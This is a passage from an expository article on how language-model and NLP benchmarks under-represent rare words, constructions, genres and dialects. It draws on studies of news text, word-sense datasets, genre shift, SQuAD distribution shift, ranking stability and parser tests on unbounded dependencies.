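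Newspapers are another convenient source. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) analysed opening paragraphs from the New York Times, and imitations by six language models, using a detailed grammar of English that linguists built by hand. The grammar can analyse about 94% of well-edited English text. The New York Times-style data contained 289 of its 298 rules for building phrases, 1,105 of its 1,398 classes of word and 27,311 of its 44,366 dictionary entries. Nearly every rule therefore occurs somewhere in news text, but a larger share of the word classes and dictionary entries is missing.

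Some constructions are still extremely rare there. Zamaraeva and colleagues list five that occurred at most once in a newspaper sample and more than ten times in model-written samples of similar size:

- sequences of numbers
- one-word fragments such as "But!"
- descriptions in brackets, as in "Some person (tall) was running away"
- pairs of mass nouns, such as "sand and gravel"
- phrases of measurement, as in "We slept the last mile"

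They warn that this could be chance. Suppose a construction occurs 12 times in two equal samples and each occurrence is equally likely to fall in either one. The chance that the newspaper sample contains at most one is 13/4,096, or about 0.3%. Among nearly 300 rules, luck could produce one such case, but five are harder to explain that way. However, occurrences cluster, and a single article could supply a dozen sequences of numbers, so the calculation overstates the evidence. The newspaper's house style is a plausible cause for some of the five, since an editor would probably delete "But!". The comparison also misses any constructions that the grammar lacks.

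### Who writes the items

Many benchmarks contain sentences written only for the benchmark. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about a paragraph, and suggested spending four minutes on it. The workers could see the answer while they wrote the question. Rajpurkar and colleagues told them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting, but according to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the workers often borrowed wording from the paragraph anyway. Their questions probably contain fewer of the odd and indirect phrasings that people use when they don't know what the answer looks like.

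Instructions can also make a construction too common. Hossain and colleagues note that workers asked to contradict a sentence often use a negation, although natural contradictions often have none (as in "she was in Rome" and "she spent that whole week in Oslo").

Bean and colleagues found items written by language models in 31.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed. The New York Times comparison suggests that using such items narrows a benchmark's vocabulary. In samples of 25,000 sentences, the human text contained between 5,302 and 6,212 dictionary entries that a given model never used, while each model used between 2,015 and 2,745 that the humans didn't. But when Zamaraeva and colleagues drew a sample of the same size from all six models combined, it had more distinct entries than the human text, so using several models may help a good deal.

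The evidence on rare word classes is mixed. The human sample contained 66 word classes that no model used, nearly all of them infrequent, and the six models together used 70 that the humans didn't. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current models.

Templates narrow the choice of words even further. A template is a sentence pattern with slots that a program fills from a list. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, used templates to generate about 350,000 sentence pairs that test grammar, including subject-verb agreement. The pairs include many examples of structures that are rare in ordinary text, but the agreement tests use only a small set of hand-picked verbs.

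*Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) kept the templates and filled them with about a thousand verbs. For each verb, a model passes if it gives the correct form a higher probability than the incorrect one. When the verb was in a subordinate clause, as in "the teachers think the child sleeps", one version of BERT passed 89% of the original tests and 67% of the expanded ones. Nearly all scores fell across four models, including those on templates from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs that covers a wider range of grammar. The drop reached 40% for verbs to which the models gave a low probability in context.

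Even the expanded test probably overstates the models' ability. Newman and colleagues started with 3,562 verbs but could use only those whose singular and plural forms were both single units in a model's vocabulary. That left between 980 and 1,265 verbs, and the excluded ones were presumably rarer.

The original tests have a reasonable defence. In the same construction, 92% of the probability BERT gave to these verbs went to correct forms, because it favoured the verbs it handled well. A short list of common verbs can therefore fairly indicate what a model will write, but it can be a bad guide to whether the model has learned a rule that applies to every verb.

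### Disputed items

Benchmark makers often ask several people to label the same item and drop it if they disagree. SNLI, a widely used collection of sentence pairs from 2015, has no agreed label for about 2% of the pairs checked this way, and its makers left those pairs out of their experiments. That 2% is ten times the share of the 0.2% phenomena in the earlier examples. If labellers disagreed on most examples of such a phenomenon, this step could nearly remove it from the benchmark.

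Other tasks produce much more disagreement. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had four experts review the longer answers their annotators had marked, and the experts judged 31% of them to be correct but debatable. A benchmark restricted to clear-cut answers would have excluded these. Their benchmark, Natural Questions, instead has five sets of annotations for every test question and keeps questions for which annotators marked no answer.

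Items that annotators disagree about plausibly contain more rare phenomena than others, because an unusual word sense or construction can confuse people as well as systems. But annotators also disagree about ordinary sentences, so we can't infer the cause from the rate of disagreement.

### Why many benchmarks can share one gap

Using more benchmarks helps if their gaps are independent. If ten benchmarks each lack a random 30% of phenomena, only about six phenomena in a million will be missing from all ten (0.3^10). But if all ten are drawn from one corpus, any phenomenon missing from the corpus will be missing from all of them. Averaging their scores reduces noise but doesn't fill that gap.

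Benchmarks often share sources. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, and that 7.7% took all their items from another benchmark. QNLI, for example, takes its questions from SQuAD, so it also covers only well-linked Wikipedia articles. The Chinese and Persian datasets share no text with SQuAD but have the same bias toward popular topics.

The standard tests of word meaning have the same problem. In *Semantic overfitting*, Ilievski, Postma and Vossen (2016) examined 13 English datasets for five tasks in which a system must work out what an expression refers to. They note that the datasets for word senses and verb meanings mostly come from the same period, and some from the same corpus. The usual meaning of a word changes over time. For example, "mobile" once typically meant a decoration that hangs from the ceiling, and now typically means a phone.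 So in test sets from a single period, the same meaning of a word will be the most common one.

### Thirteen datasets and one horse

Ilievski and colleagues explain their measures with the word "horse", which has four meanings in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. *Observed ambiguity* is the number of meanings that an expression has in a dataset. If "horse" occurs only as a chess piece, its observed ambiguity is 1. *Dominance* is the share of an expression's occurrences that have its most common meaning in that dataset. If 80 out of 100 occurrences of "horse" refer to the chess piece, the word's dominance is 0.8. The *ratio of observed to listed meanings* is the observed ambiguity divided by the number of meanings in WordNet. If a dataset contains one of the four meanings of "horse", the ratio is 0.25. For each dataset, Ilievski and colleagues averaged these values over expressions.

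| Task | Datasets | Observed ambiguity | Dominance | Observed/listed meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sense of a word | 5 | 1.10–1.25 | 0.93–0.97 | 0.20–0.26 |
| Choosing the meaning of a verb | 1 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Linking a name to an entity | 3 | 1.06–1.19 | 0.97–0.98 | no full list |
| Matching mentions of one entity | 1 | 1.59 | 0.92 | no full list |
| Matching mentions of one event | 3 | 1.61–4.97 | 0.69–0.89 | no full list |

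The word-sense datasets lacked, on average, between 74% and 80% of an ambiguous word's dictionary senses. Across all the tasks, the dominant meaning accounted for about 90% of occurrences. The event datasets were the most ambiguous, partly because some of their makers deliberately added ambiguity. Ilievski and colleagues left out the dictionary comparison for names and events because no list contains everyone called Ronaldo or every goal scored by someone with that name.

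Ilievski and colleagues also ran the same analysis in the other direction, from meanings to expressions. The chess piece called a "horse" is also called a "knight", so a dataset that only uses "horse" contains one of its two names. The word-sense datasets lacked 60% to 64% of the listed expressions for a meaning. They conclude that the datasets are strongly biased towards a small and popular part of the world and largely omit the long tail.

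Part of this result follows from arithmetic. A word that occurs once in a dataset can appear with only one meaning, so its observed ambiguity and dominance must both be 1, however the word is used elsewhere. If the dictionary lists four meanings, three must be missing. The averages count every expression equally, so a word that occurs once affects them as much as a word that occurs fifty times.

To see how large this effect could be, imagine a word whose four meanings make up 65%, 20%, 10% and 5% of its real use, and sample its occurrences at random. If p_j is the share of meaning j, the expected number of meanings in n occurrences is

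Σ [1 − (1 − p_j)^n]

| Occurrences in the test set | Expected meanings observed | Share of listed meanings missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.53 | 62% |
| 5 | 2.30 | 42% |
| 10 | 2.95 | 26% |
| 50 | 3.92 | 2% |

If every word in a test set were like this one, and five words in eight occurred once and the others twice, observed ambiguity would average 1.20, dominance would average 0.90, and 70% of the listed meanings would be missing. These numbers are close to those Ilievski and colleagues measured, even though the sample in this example is faithful. The real word-sense test sets have only about 500 to 2,500 items each, so words that occur once or twice are probably very common in them.

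The same paper also reports that a program that always picks a word's most frequent sense gets about 65% of the items right in four of the word-sense datasets, and 55% in the other. The program usually learns which sense is most frequent from separate data, so it doesn't automatically get a word right just because the word occurs only once in the test set. Its errors show that roughly a third of the items have a less common sense. The test sets therefore contain a fair number of uncommon senses overall, but too few examples of any one to measure how well a system handles it.

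Larger samples would not remove all of the dominance of a word's most common sense, because some of it is in the language itself, and a faithful benchmark should reproduce that part. *How Dominant is the Commonest Sense of a Word?* (Kilgarriff, 2004) presents a mathematical model of how often each sense of a word occurs. In this model, the more often a word occurs in a corpus, the more dominant its most common sense is expected to be. Very uneven distributions are also much more likely than even ones, particularly for common words.

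The missing 74% to 80% is good evidence that the test sets leave most listed senses untested, but weak evidence that they contain fewer rare senses than the language they stand for. A dictionary doesn't record how often each sense is used, and any small sample of language will lack most of the senses it lists. Ilievski and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that the data may correctly represent one period and genre, but object that systems tested on such data never have to handle another.

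### Comparisons with real use

Better evidence comes from comparing benchmarks with logs of what people ask, as *RealSWE* (2026) does for programming. It compares 718 requests that users sent to coding assistants with 1,229 problem descriptions from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair. In 88% of the real requests, users wrote little more than a bare statement of the problem, such as "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the benchmark's problems were like this. The others often included help such as steps to reproduce the fault or details of the user's system. The benchmark's language was also much more formal.

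Terse requests are the most common kind in real use but are rare in the benchmark. With shares of 88% and 7%, the gap between the benchmark score and accuracy in real use is 0.81 times the difference in accuracy between full and terse requests. If a system does 10 points worse on terse requests, the benchmark overstates its accuracy by about 8 points. Writers in the two groups sounded about equally certain, so the mismatch doesn't extend to every feature of language.

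Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared about 6,000 real questions on climate change with ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. The share of questions on atmospheric science was about 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark. Users often asked about climate policy and the energy transition, but the benchmark had almost no questions on either. As many as 60% of the benchmark's questions asked for a fact, roughly 40 points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing. These differences in question type persisted within atmospheric science, so the choice of topics can't fully explain them.

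Logs also represent a target population imperfectly. The climate questions came from two public collections of chatbot conversations and a French service that specialises in climate. Users of these sources may not be typical, although the mix of topics was very similar in all three, which is reassuring. The labels are limited too, because a language model assigned them and broad categories such as "policy" can't reveal rare words or constructions.

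Broader audits find that benchmarks omit whole activities. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025) identifies six common uses of language models and finds that the metrics in current benchmarks don't cover two of them, reviewing work and organising data. A benchmark can also cover less than its name suggests. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, point out that a "poetry" benchmark may never test haiku. They built a search tool that takes a description of a use and retrieves relevant items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks, so that people can check for such gaps.

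Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, automate the search for gaps with a sparse autoencoder, which separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each with a short description. A concept counts as well covered if its feature is much more active on the benchmark's items than the average feature. Across ten benchmarks, a few concepts had very high coverage and most had little. English football, especially the Manchester teams, was among the best covered. The researchers found 314 concepts missing from all ten benchmarks, including regulatory compliance and an assistant explaining why it needs more information. In a separate analysis of SWE-bench, compilation and computer security were among the least covered concepts, and none of its 12 source projects is a compiler or a security library.

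The uneven coverage doesn't by itself prove bias, for the same reason that the missing dictionary senses don't. Bohacek and colleagues compare each concept with the average concept, but language roughly follows Zipf's law, so even a faithful sample would contain a few concepts very often and most of them rarely. Their method is more convincing when it shows that a benchmark omits a specific concept that clearly belongs to its subject. It can't find concepts that the model doesn't represent, and those may be the rarest of all.

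### Exams have no target population

A coverage gap is hard to define for exam-style benchmarks, because exam questions have no natural frequency. Examiners write them to cover part of a syllabus or to separate strong candidates from weak ones, so a collection of them isn't a sample of what people ordinarily say or write. MMLU, the 57-subject exam, has shares b_k like any other benchmark, but it has no corresponding t_k until somebody specifies a use. A standard error for its score, of the kind Miller recommends, describes how the score might vary over other questions that similar examiners could have written.

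Exam questions may well contain more rare words than ordinary language does, since a medical exam is full of terms like "stenosis". But their form is unusually regular, because they tend to be complete, well edited and answerable. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict performance on larger numbers. Bean and colleagues also observe that exams rarely repeat a question in different words, although small changes of wording are known to affect language models.

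An exam can still be informative if it doesn't resemble what it predicts. A driving theory test, for example, involves no driving. The relevant standard is *construct validity*, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. One part of it is *content validity*, which requires the items to represent all the important aspects of that ability. Examiners know from long experience what people who pass an exam can usually also do. Language models have a different mix of strengths from people, so making the same inference about them requires new evidence.

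Benchmark papers often give no evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 53.4% of papers offered some evidence of this, known as construct validity, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are widely used.

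## How much do scores fall when the genre changes?

Many rare phenomena belong to a particular genre, so a benchmark that omits the genre omits all of them. *GENTLE* (Aoyama, Behzad et al., 2023) presents about 18,000 tokens of English in eight unusual genres, including medical notes, course syllabuses, mathematical proofs and threat letters. It compares these with GUM, a Georgetown University collection that then covered 12 more familiar genres such as news, fiction, travel guides and conversation. About 24% of the tokens in the proofs and syllabuses, and 22% of those in the medical notes, were words or symbols that never occur in GUM, compared with only 5% in the threat letters. Passives were more than twice as common in medical notes and proofs as in GUM overall, and many "sentences" in the syllabuses were fragments such as "Week 3 - JavaScript Fundamentals".

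A larger test set from the same genre still won't cover phenomena that occur only in other genres. If a phenomenon occurs only in medical notes, a news benchmark will lack it even with a million items.

### How one newspaper became the standard

The usual benchmark for English parsing consisted of news. It came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of American English from the late 1980s and 1990s annotated with parts of speech and grammatical structure. Taylor, Marcus and Santorini, who describe how the project worked, also list computer manuals, nursing notes and telephone conversations among its materials. But the part from the Wall Street Journal was large, at about a million words, and the Treebank's makers distributed it widely. *Annotating predicate argument structure*, which they published in 1994, already mentions its use as a gold standard for testing parsers. Researchers settled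 on training parsers on sections 2 to 21 of the newspaper part and testing them on section 23. A parser's published score therefore usually measured how well it handled text from the same newspaper it was trained on.

Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, tested a parser on the Brown Corpus instead. The grammatically annotated part of that corpus is mostly fiction, such as romance, mystery and science fiction. McClosky, Charniak and Johnson (2006), in *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation*, report his results as F1 scores, which combine the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of the correct phrases that it finds.

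| Training text | Test text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | Wall Street Journal | 86.4 |
| Wall Street Journal | Brown | 80.6 |
| Brown | Brown | 84.0 |
| Both | Brown | 84.3 |

The newspaper-trained parser scored 5.8 points lower on Brown than on newspaper text. Training on Brown instead reduced the gap to 2.4 points, which remained either because fiction is harder to parse or because the Brown training set was only about half as large. The mismatch between training and test text accounts for the other 3.4 points.

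McClosky and colleagues found a similar fall, from 89.7 to 82.9, for a parser by Eugene Charniak. They then had the parser analyse up to 2.5 million unlabelled sentences from the Los Angeles Times and trained it on those analyses. They also added a second program to choose among its candidate answers. Together these changes raised the score on Brown to 87.8, close to the 88.4 of a system trained on labelled Brown text. The extra sentences were also news, so they didn't make the training text any more like fiction. McClosky and colleagues suggest that these sentences filled gaps in the small labelled sample. If so, part of the original fall came from phenomena that occur in newspapers, but too rarely for a parser to learn them from a million words.

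Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, argues that newspaper text is not inherently standard and became the norm mostly through "historical coincidence", because it was available when researchers needed labelled data. If the field had started a decade or two later, she suggests, social media might have been the norm, and newspapers, with their clipped headlines, might have looked like bad English. Some very ordinary constructions are also rare in newspapers. She quotes a 2014 comparison in which imperatives were about a hundred times as common in web text as in newswire (though newswire contains more of some rare constructions than the Brown corpus does).

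Plank describes a dataset as a sample from a "variety space", whose dimensions include language, dialect, genre, topic and the writer's age. She gives the example of a program trained on the Wall Street Journal to label parts of speech. It labelled 97.9% of words correctly in the newspaper, about 92% in emails and 86.5% in reviews by people under 35. The newspaper's test section and those reviews had the same rate of unfamiliar words, 20%, so new vocabulary can't explain the difference between them. Accuracy was 92.3% on one sample from Twitter and 67.2% on another, so "Twitter" is evidently too broad a label to predict a score. However, different teams prepared the two samples, and some of the difference may come from how they labelled the words.

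Levine and Zeldes (2025), in *GUMBridge*, studied the inference that lets a reader of "There is a house. The door is red" understand which door is meant. They note that the three English collections commonly used to test this consist entirely of Wall Street Journal articles that are more than 30 years old and predate the common use of expressions like "cell phone". Their replacement covers 24 genres.

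### Eight unusual genres

Aoyama and colleagues trained standard programs for several tasks on GUM, then tested them on new text from GUM and on the eight unusual genres. The programs date from 2020 to 2023, so their scores are better evidence of how genre affects a test than of what current systems can do.

| Task | GUM | GENTLE | Lowest genre | Highest genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | 88.3 | 75.2 (syllabuses) | 95.9 (esports commentary) |
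| Grammatical relations between words | 87.2 | 72.4 | 59.9 (syllabuses) | 82.8 (threat letters) |
| Finding and classifying entities | 76.9 | 72.7 | 63.9 (legal documents) | 82.7 (proofs) |
| Which expressions refer to the same thing | 66.1 | 34.7 | 9.7 (dictionary entries) | 49.4 (threat letters) |
| Relations between clauses and sentences | 49.6 | 37.6 | 29.3 (esports commentary) | 51.5 (legal documents) |

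Average scores fell on every task, but no single genre was hardest for all of them. Proofs were among the worst genres for grammar and the best for finding entities, because most of their entities are mathematical variables, which are easy to spot. The entity-finding score on GUM's own news articles was 68.6, below the average for the unusual genres.

Aoyama and colleagues chose these genres because they were extreme, so the average fall across them doesn't estimate what a typical user would see. If such texts made up 5% of use and the rest resembled GUM, a fall of 14.8 points on grammatical relations would lower the overall score by only 0.7 points. The samples are also tiny, with two to five documents per genre. The poetry contains an unusual number of animals solely because it includes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

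A second annotator labelled about a tenth of the text, and their agreement with the final labels gives some idea of how hard the text was. For grammatical relations, the annotator agreed with the final labels on 84.7% of words, while the program scored 76.2% on the same passages. In legal documents the two were almost equal, at 83.5% and 82.8%. Dictionary entries were hard for both, at 73.0% and 59.0%. Proofs were hard mainly for the program, which scored 50.7% against the annotator's 83.6%. So the fall in proofs is mostly a failure of the program, whereas much of the fall in dictionary entries could come from unclear labels. Annotators can disagree about small details. In "410 U.S. 113", the legal citation for Roe v. Wade, one treated the case number as the main word and the other chose the volume.

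### Other reasons for a lower score

A score can fall in a new genre even if the genre contains no unfamiliar phenomena. The text may be harder for everyone, or its annotators may have followed different rules from those used for the training data. Topics and dates may also have changed, so that new names appear in familiar kinds of sentence. The most informative experiments change one of these factors and keep the others as constant as possible.

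Coreference resolution is the task of working out which expressions refer to the same thing, and its usual benchmark is OntoNotes. In *OntoGUM*, Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes (2021) converted the labels in GUM's 12 genres to OntoNotes's annotation rules. The best system of the time, which used the language model SpanBERT, scored 79.6 on OntoNotes and 64.6 on the converted texts. An older program based on hand-written rules fell from 57.8 to 39.7. Differences in annotation can explain very little of either fall, because the researchers had three people label some of the text from scratch and found only eight conversion errors among 371 expressions.

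The SpanBERT system scored only 60.6 on news, compared with 73.3 on video blogs, even though about 30% of its training text, OntoNotes, is newswire. Zhu and colleagues point to pronouns, which are usually easier to resolve than names and descriptions. Pronouns made up 66% of the expressions in the video blogs and 19% in the news. The system also received information about who was speaking, which it wouldn't normally have. The exact score for video blogs is uncertain because they came from only five documents. Still, a genre very different from the training text can be easier if it contains more of the expressions a system resolves well.

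Without such a conversion, a comparison between genres can be misleading. *Worth Their Weights?* (2026) evaluates newer programs that identify how parts of a text relate, for example as cause and result. One scored 52.5 on Wall Street Journal articles and 46.5 on GUM, but GUM's labels were more finely divided. On finding which stretches of text belong together, a part of the task that doesn't use those labels, it scored 75.2 on the Journal articles and 72.3 on GUM. At least some of the six-point gap therefore probably comes from the labels.

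In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) tested how an article's date affects scores, keeping the genre and publisher the same. The CoNLL-2003 benchmark, from Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder's *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, tests how well systems find names of people, places, organisations and other entities. Its English test articles are Reuters news from December 1996. Liu and Ritter labelled a similar amount of Reuters news from December 2020, mixing in some of the old articles to check that they were following the original labelling rules. They trained more than 20 models on the old training data and tested them on both sets.

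The worst model's F1 score fell by 20% of its original value, but the best models' scores did not fall, and RoBERTa and the largest T5 model improved by just under 1%. To check whether the weaker models had become too closely tuned to the old test, Liu and Ritter reshuffled the 1996 articles into new training and test sets. The model that had lost 20% on recent news gained 2.5% on the reshuffled test, so tuning did not explain its fall. They attribute most of the falls to the age of the general text the models first learned from. RoBERTa and T5 used text running to 2018 or 2019, while several of the weaker models used text from 2014 or earlier. Model size and design also mattered. Anyone who looked only at the old test would have underestimated how much the field had improved.

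### What a human baseline adds

The strongest experiment on harder text concerns SQuAD, the set of questions about Wikipedia passages. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new tests, one from Wikipedia and three from other sources, using SQuAD's original software and nearly the same instructions to workers. They then ran more than 100 existing models on the new tests. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each test themselves, after practising on 500 others. The scores are again F1, which here measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer.

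| New passages from | Average fall for models | Fall for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

On Amazon reviews, the models' scores fell by 17 points and the human score fell by 3. Nearly all of the human fall also appeared on the new Wikipedia test, where the kind of text had hardly changed. If the Amazon questions were just harder or more ambiguous, the human score should have fallen a lot too, so difficulty that affects both humans and models explains only a small part of the models' fall. The models also lost little on the new Wikipedia passages, so they are unlikely to have merely adapted to the old test questions.

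Subtracting the drop in human scores from the drop in model scores is only an approximate correction, because the human scores were above 90 on every test and a passage can be harder for a program for reasons that don't affect people. But without the human scores, nobody could have told whether the model scores fell because the models generalised poorly or because the questions were harder.

The experiment also helps to separate the two parts of the gap formula, a changed mix of phenomena and changed accuracy on the same phenomena. Miller, Krauth and colleagues sorted the questions by answer type, by grammatical difference between question and passage, and by the reasoning required. They then reweighted a model's accuracy on each category in SQuAD to match the mix in a new test. Reweighting by answer type or grammatical difference explained only a small fraction of the falls in score, and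 reweighting by reasoning explained almost none. The models did worse on the same categories of question when the source changed.

This counts against a simple version of the coverage-gap argument, in which benchmarks contain too few hard categories and reweighting would correct the score. A version with narrower categories could still hold. "Questions whose answer is a person" is a very broad category, and its Amazon passages could contain many rare words and constructions that its Wikipedia passages lack. If researchers could divide the questions finely enough, they might find that the mix of categories explains more of the fall. Miller and colleagues leave the cause open.

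### Language models and dialects

Large language models learn from far more varied text than these systems did, so there's less reason to expect their scores to fall so steeply when the genre changes. But Chinese speakers often omit a pronoun when the listener can infer it, and *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) reports that language models' success in handling these omissions still varies substantially across six genres. The models were decent at recognising an omitted pronoun that refers to something, with F1 scores of about 71 to 72. They were much worse when the pronoun refers to nothing, like "it" in "it is raining", where one model scored 45 and the rest scored 13 or less.

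A dialect also combines many phenomena, and most benchmarks are written in the standard variety. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions using grammatical rules from several varieties of English, for example changing "you" to "y'all". It reports results only for questions that a model had answered correctly in standard American English. When these questions were put into African American English, three models still answered between 84% and 92% of the MMLU questions correctly, and 98% or 99% of a set of science questions.

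These numbers overstate the net loss. The researchers tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly in standard English, so every model starts at 100%. Lucky guesses in standard English can therefore only add to the measured loss, and questions that a model got wrong in standard English but would have got right in the dialect don't count. The comparison between dialects is a bit more informative, because the same selection applies to each. On MMLU, the models scored 0.6 to 4.9 points higher in Chicano English than in African American English.

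Artificial rewriting may also make a test too easy. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gave 25 models the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the models scored 91.2% in English, 87.1% with the model's translation and 81.2% with the human one. Using the model's translation instead of the human one removed more than half of the gap with English. This evidence is about translation between languages, but text that a language model rewrites into a dialect could easily have the same problem.

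*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) cites a benchmark built partly on natural dialogues. When models had to predict or select a word, they did consistently worse with Indian English than with US English. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, used 100 short segments from recorded conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, recognised the dialect's grammatical features with an average F1 of 0.91 when it could reason before answering, well ahead of a specialised program based on BERT. But when asked to continue a conversation, it used those features less than the human speakers and the other two model set-ups did.

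Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in *DiaLLM* for Australian, Indian and Northern British English: models increasingly understand dialects but write standard English with an American slant. When they trained models further on dialect text, some of the training visibly changed how the models wrote without a matching change in benchmark scores. A benchmark that scores only correctness can miss this, because a model can understand a question in Indian English and answer it correctly in American English. That is a failure only if the user wanted a reply in their own dialect.

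### Do rankings survive?

Much of the evidence suggests that models keep roughly the same ranking when the test data changes. In the SQuAD experiment, a linear fit to models' original scores explained 97% of the variation in their scores on New York Times questions and 89% on Amazon questions. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similarly strong correlations in several image-recognition tasks, with some exceptions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that rewording benchmark questions changed recent language models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. An unrepresentative benchmark is therefore often good enough to tell which of two very different systems is better.

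A system's SQuAD score will still be a poor guide to its score in another genre, even if its rank stays the same. A standard version of BERT ranked eighth on both SQuAD and Amazon reviews, but it scored 92.7 on SQuAD and 80.8 on the reviews. Its shortfall from a perfect score was more than two and a half times as large on the reviews (19.2 points, up from 7.3). A company that relied on the SQuAD score to decide whether the system was good enough to use on reviews would have been badly misled.

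Benchmarks that overstate how well systems generalise can also understate how much the systems have improved. On average, each extra point on SQuAD went with 1.36 extra points on Amazon questions. In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, each extra point on the 1996 news went with about 2.7 extra points on the 2020 news. Better systems therefore lost less when the distribution changed.

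A strong overall correlation is also more likely when the systems differ a lot in quality. The SQuAD models ranged from early neural networks to systems near the human score, and a much better reading model will usually score higher on any text. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the part of each new score that the old score predicts, then checks whether the remainders correlate across the new tests. This better tests whether some models handle change especially well.

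Rankings among close competitors can change a lot. XLNet, which ranked first on SQuAD, came fifth on Amazon questions. It also lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times test, where models with similar SQuAD scores lost much less. Between the 1996 and 2020 news tests, one T5 model rose 11 places in a list of about 20, and Stanza, a widely used tool, fell 8.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that average benchmark scores correlated highly with people's ratings of the models in every broad area it examined. But these correlations were calculated from only four models, and in two categories, help with language and open question answering, the ratings were uncorrelated with most benchmarks.

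## What do tests of rare grammatical constructions show?

A change of genre alters hundreds of phenomena at once, so researchers can't tell from a lower score which ones a system gets wrong. They can find out by collecting a set of sentences for each construction and scoring each set separately. Rimell, Clark and Steedman (2009) did this for parsers in *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation*.

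They chose constructions in which a word appears far from where a reader interprets it. In "the paper which I wrote", "the paper" is the object of "wrote", although objects normally follow the verb. Linguists call this link an *unbounded dependency* because any number of clauses can come between its two ends, as in "the paper which I said she thought I wrote". "What do frogs eat?", the question that Katz and Lin's word-matcher got wrong, has an unbounded dependency between "what" and "eat".

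Rimell and colleagues collected 80 test sentences for each of seven constructions, or 560 sentences. Questions came from a question-answering competition, and the other sentences from the Wall Street Journal and the Brown Corpus in roughly equal parts. The researchers ran five parsers and measured the share of long-distance links between words in these sentences that each parser recovered with the right grammatical role.

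| Construction | Example | Share of Journal sentences | Share of Brown sentences | Links recovered, worst to best parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject relative | the instrument that measures depth | 10.1% | 5.7% | 54–82% |
| Object relative without a pronoun | the paper I wrote | 2.7% | 2.8% | 1–66% |
| Free relative | I heard what she said | 2.6% | 0.9% | 18–76% |
| Object relative | the paper which I wrote | 2.3% | 1.1% | 17–59% |
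| Shared final phrase | Mary saw and Susan bought the book | 2.2% | 0.9% | 35–49% |
| Subject of an embedded clause | the responsibility which the government said lay with the voters | 2.0% | 0.3% | 6–33% |
| Object question | What did you eat? | not counted | not counted | 28–41% |

Across all seven constructions, the parsers recovered between 25% and 54% of the links. The best parsers of the time scored over 90% on the standard newspaper test, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The standard measure counts every phrase in a sentence, and most phrases are easy, whereas Rimell and colleagues counted only the difficult link. Two of the five parsers also weren't designed to represent most of these links. Still, the problem didn't show up in the standard score, because these links are a fraction of a percent of all the grammatical links in a text.

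The newspaper benchmark had no shortage of these constructions. Five of the six that Rimell and colleagues counted were more common in the Journal than in Brown. If the six occur independently, about 20% of Journal sentences contain at least one, compared with 11% of Brown sentences. In this case, averaging alone hid the failures.

### Was rarity the cause?

The two best parsers, C&C and Enju, were less accurate the rarer a construction was overall, except on free relatives, where both did unusually well. Object questions provide more direct evidence. Newspapers contain few questions, and extra training on questions raised the share of links that C&C recovered in object questions from 27.5% to 81.2%.

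But Rimell and colleagues examined the C&C parser's mistakes on a separate set of sentences, where it missed 59 of 174 links. Only eight of those errors occurred because the parser's dictionary or grammar lacked a needed entry. For example, C&C failed on "shadows that they imagined were Apaches" because its training data never used "imagined" in that way. Another 21 errors came from ordinary decisions, such as whether a man poured the buckets of water into a boiler or poured the spring they came from. Parsers face such decisions in all kinds of sentences, so they would make these errors even if relative clauses were much more common.

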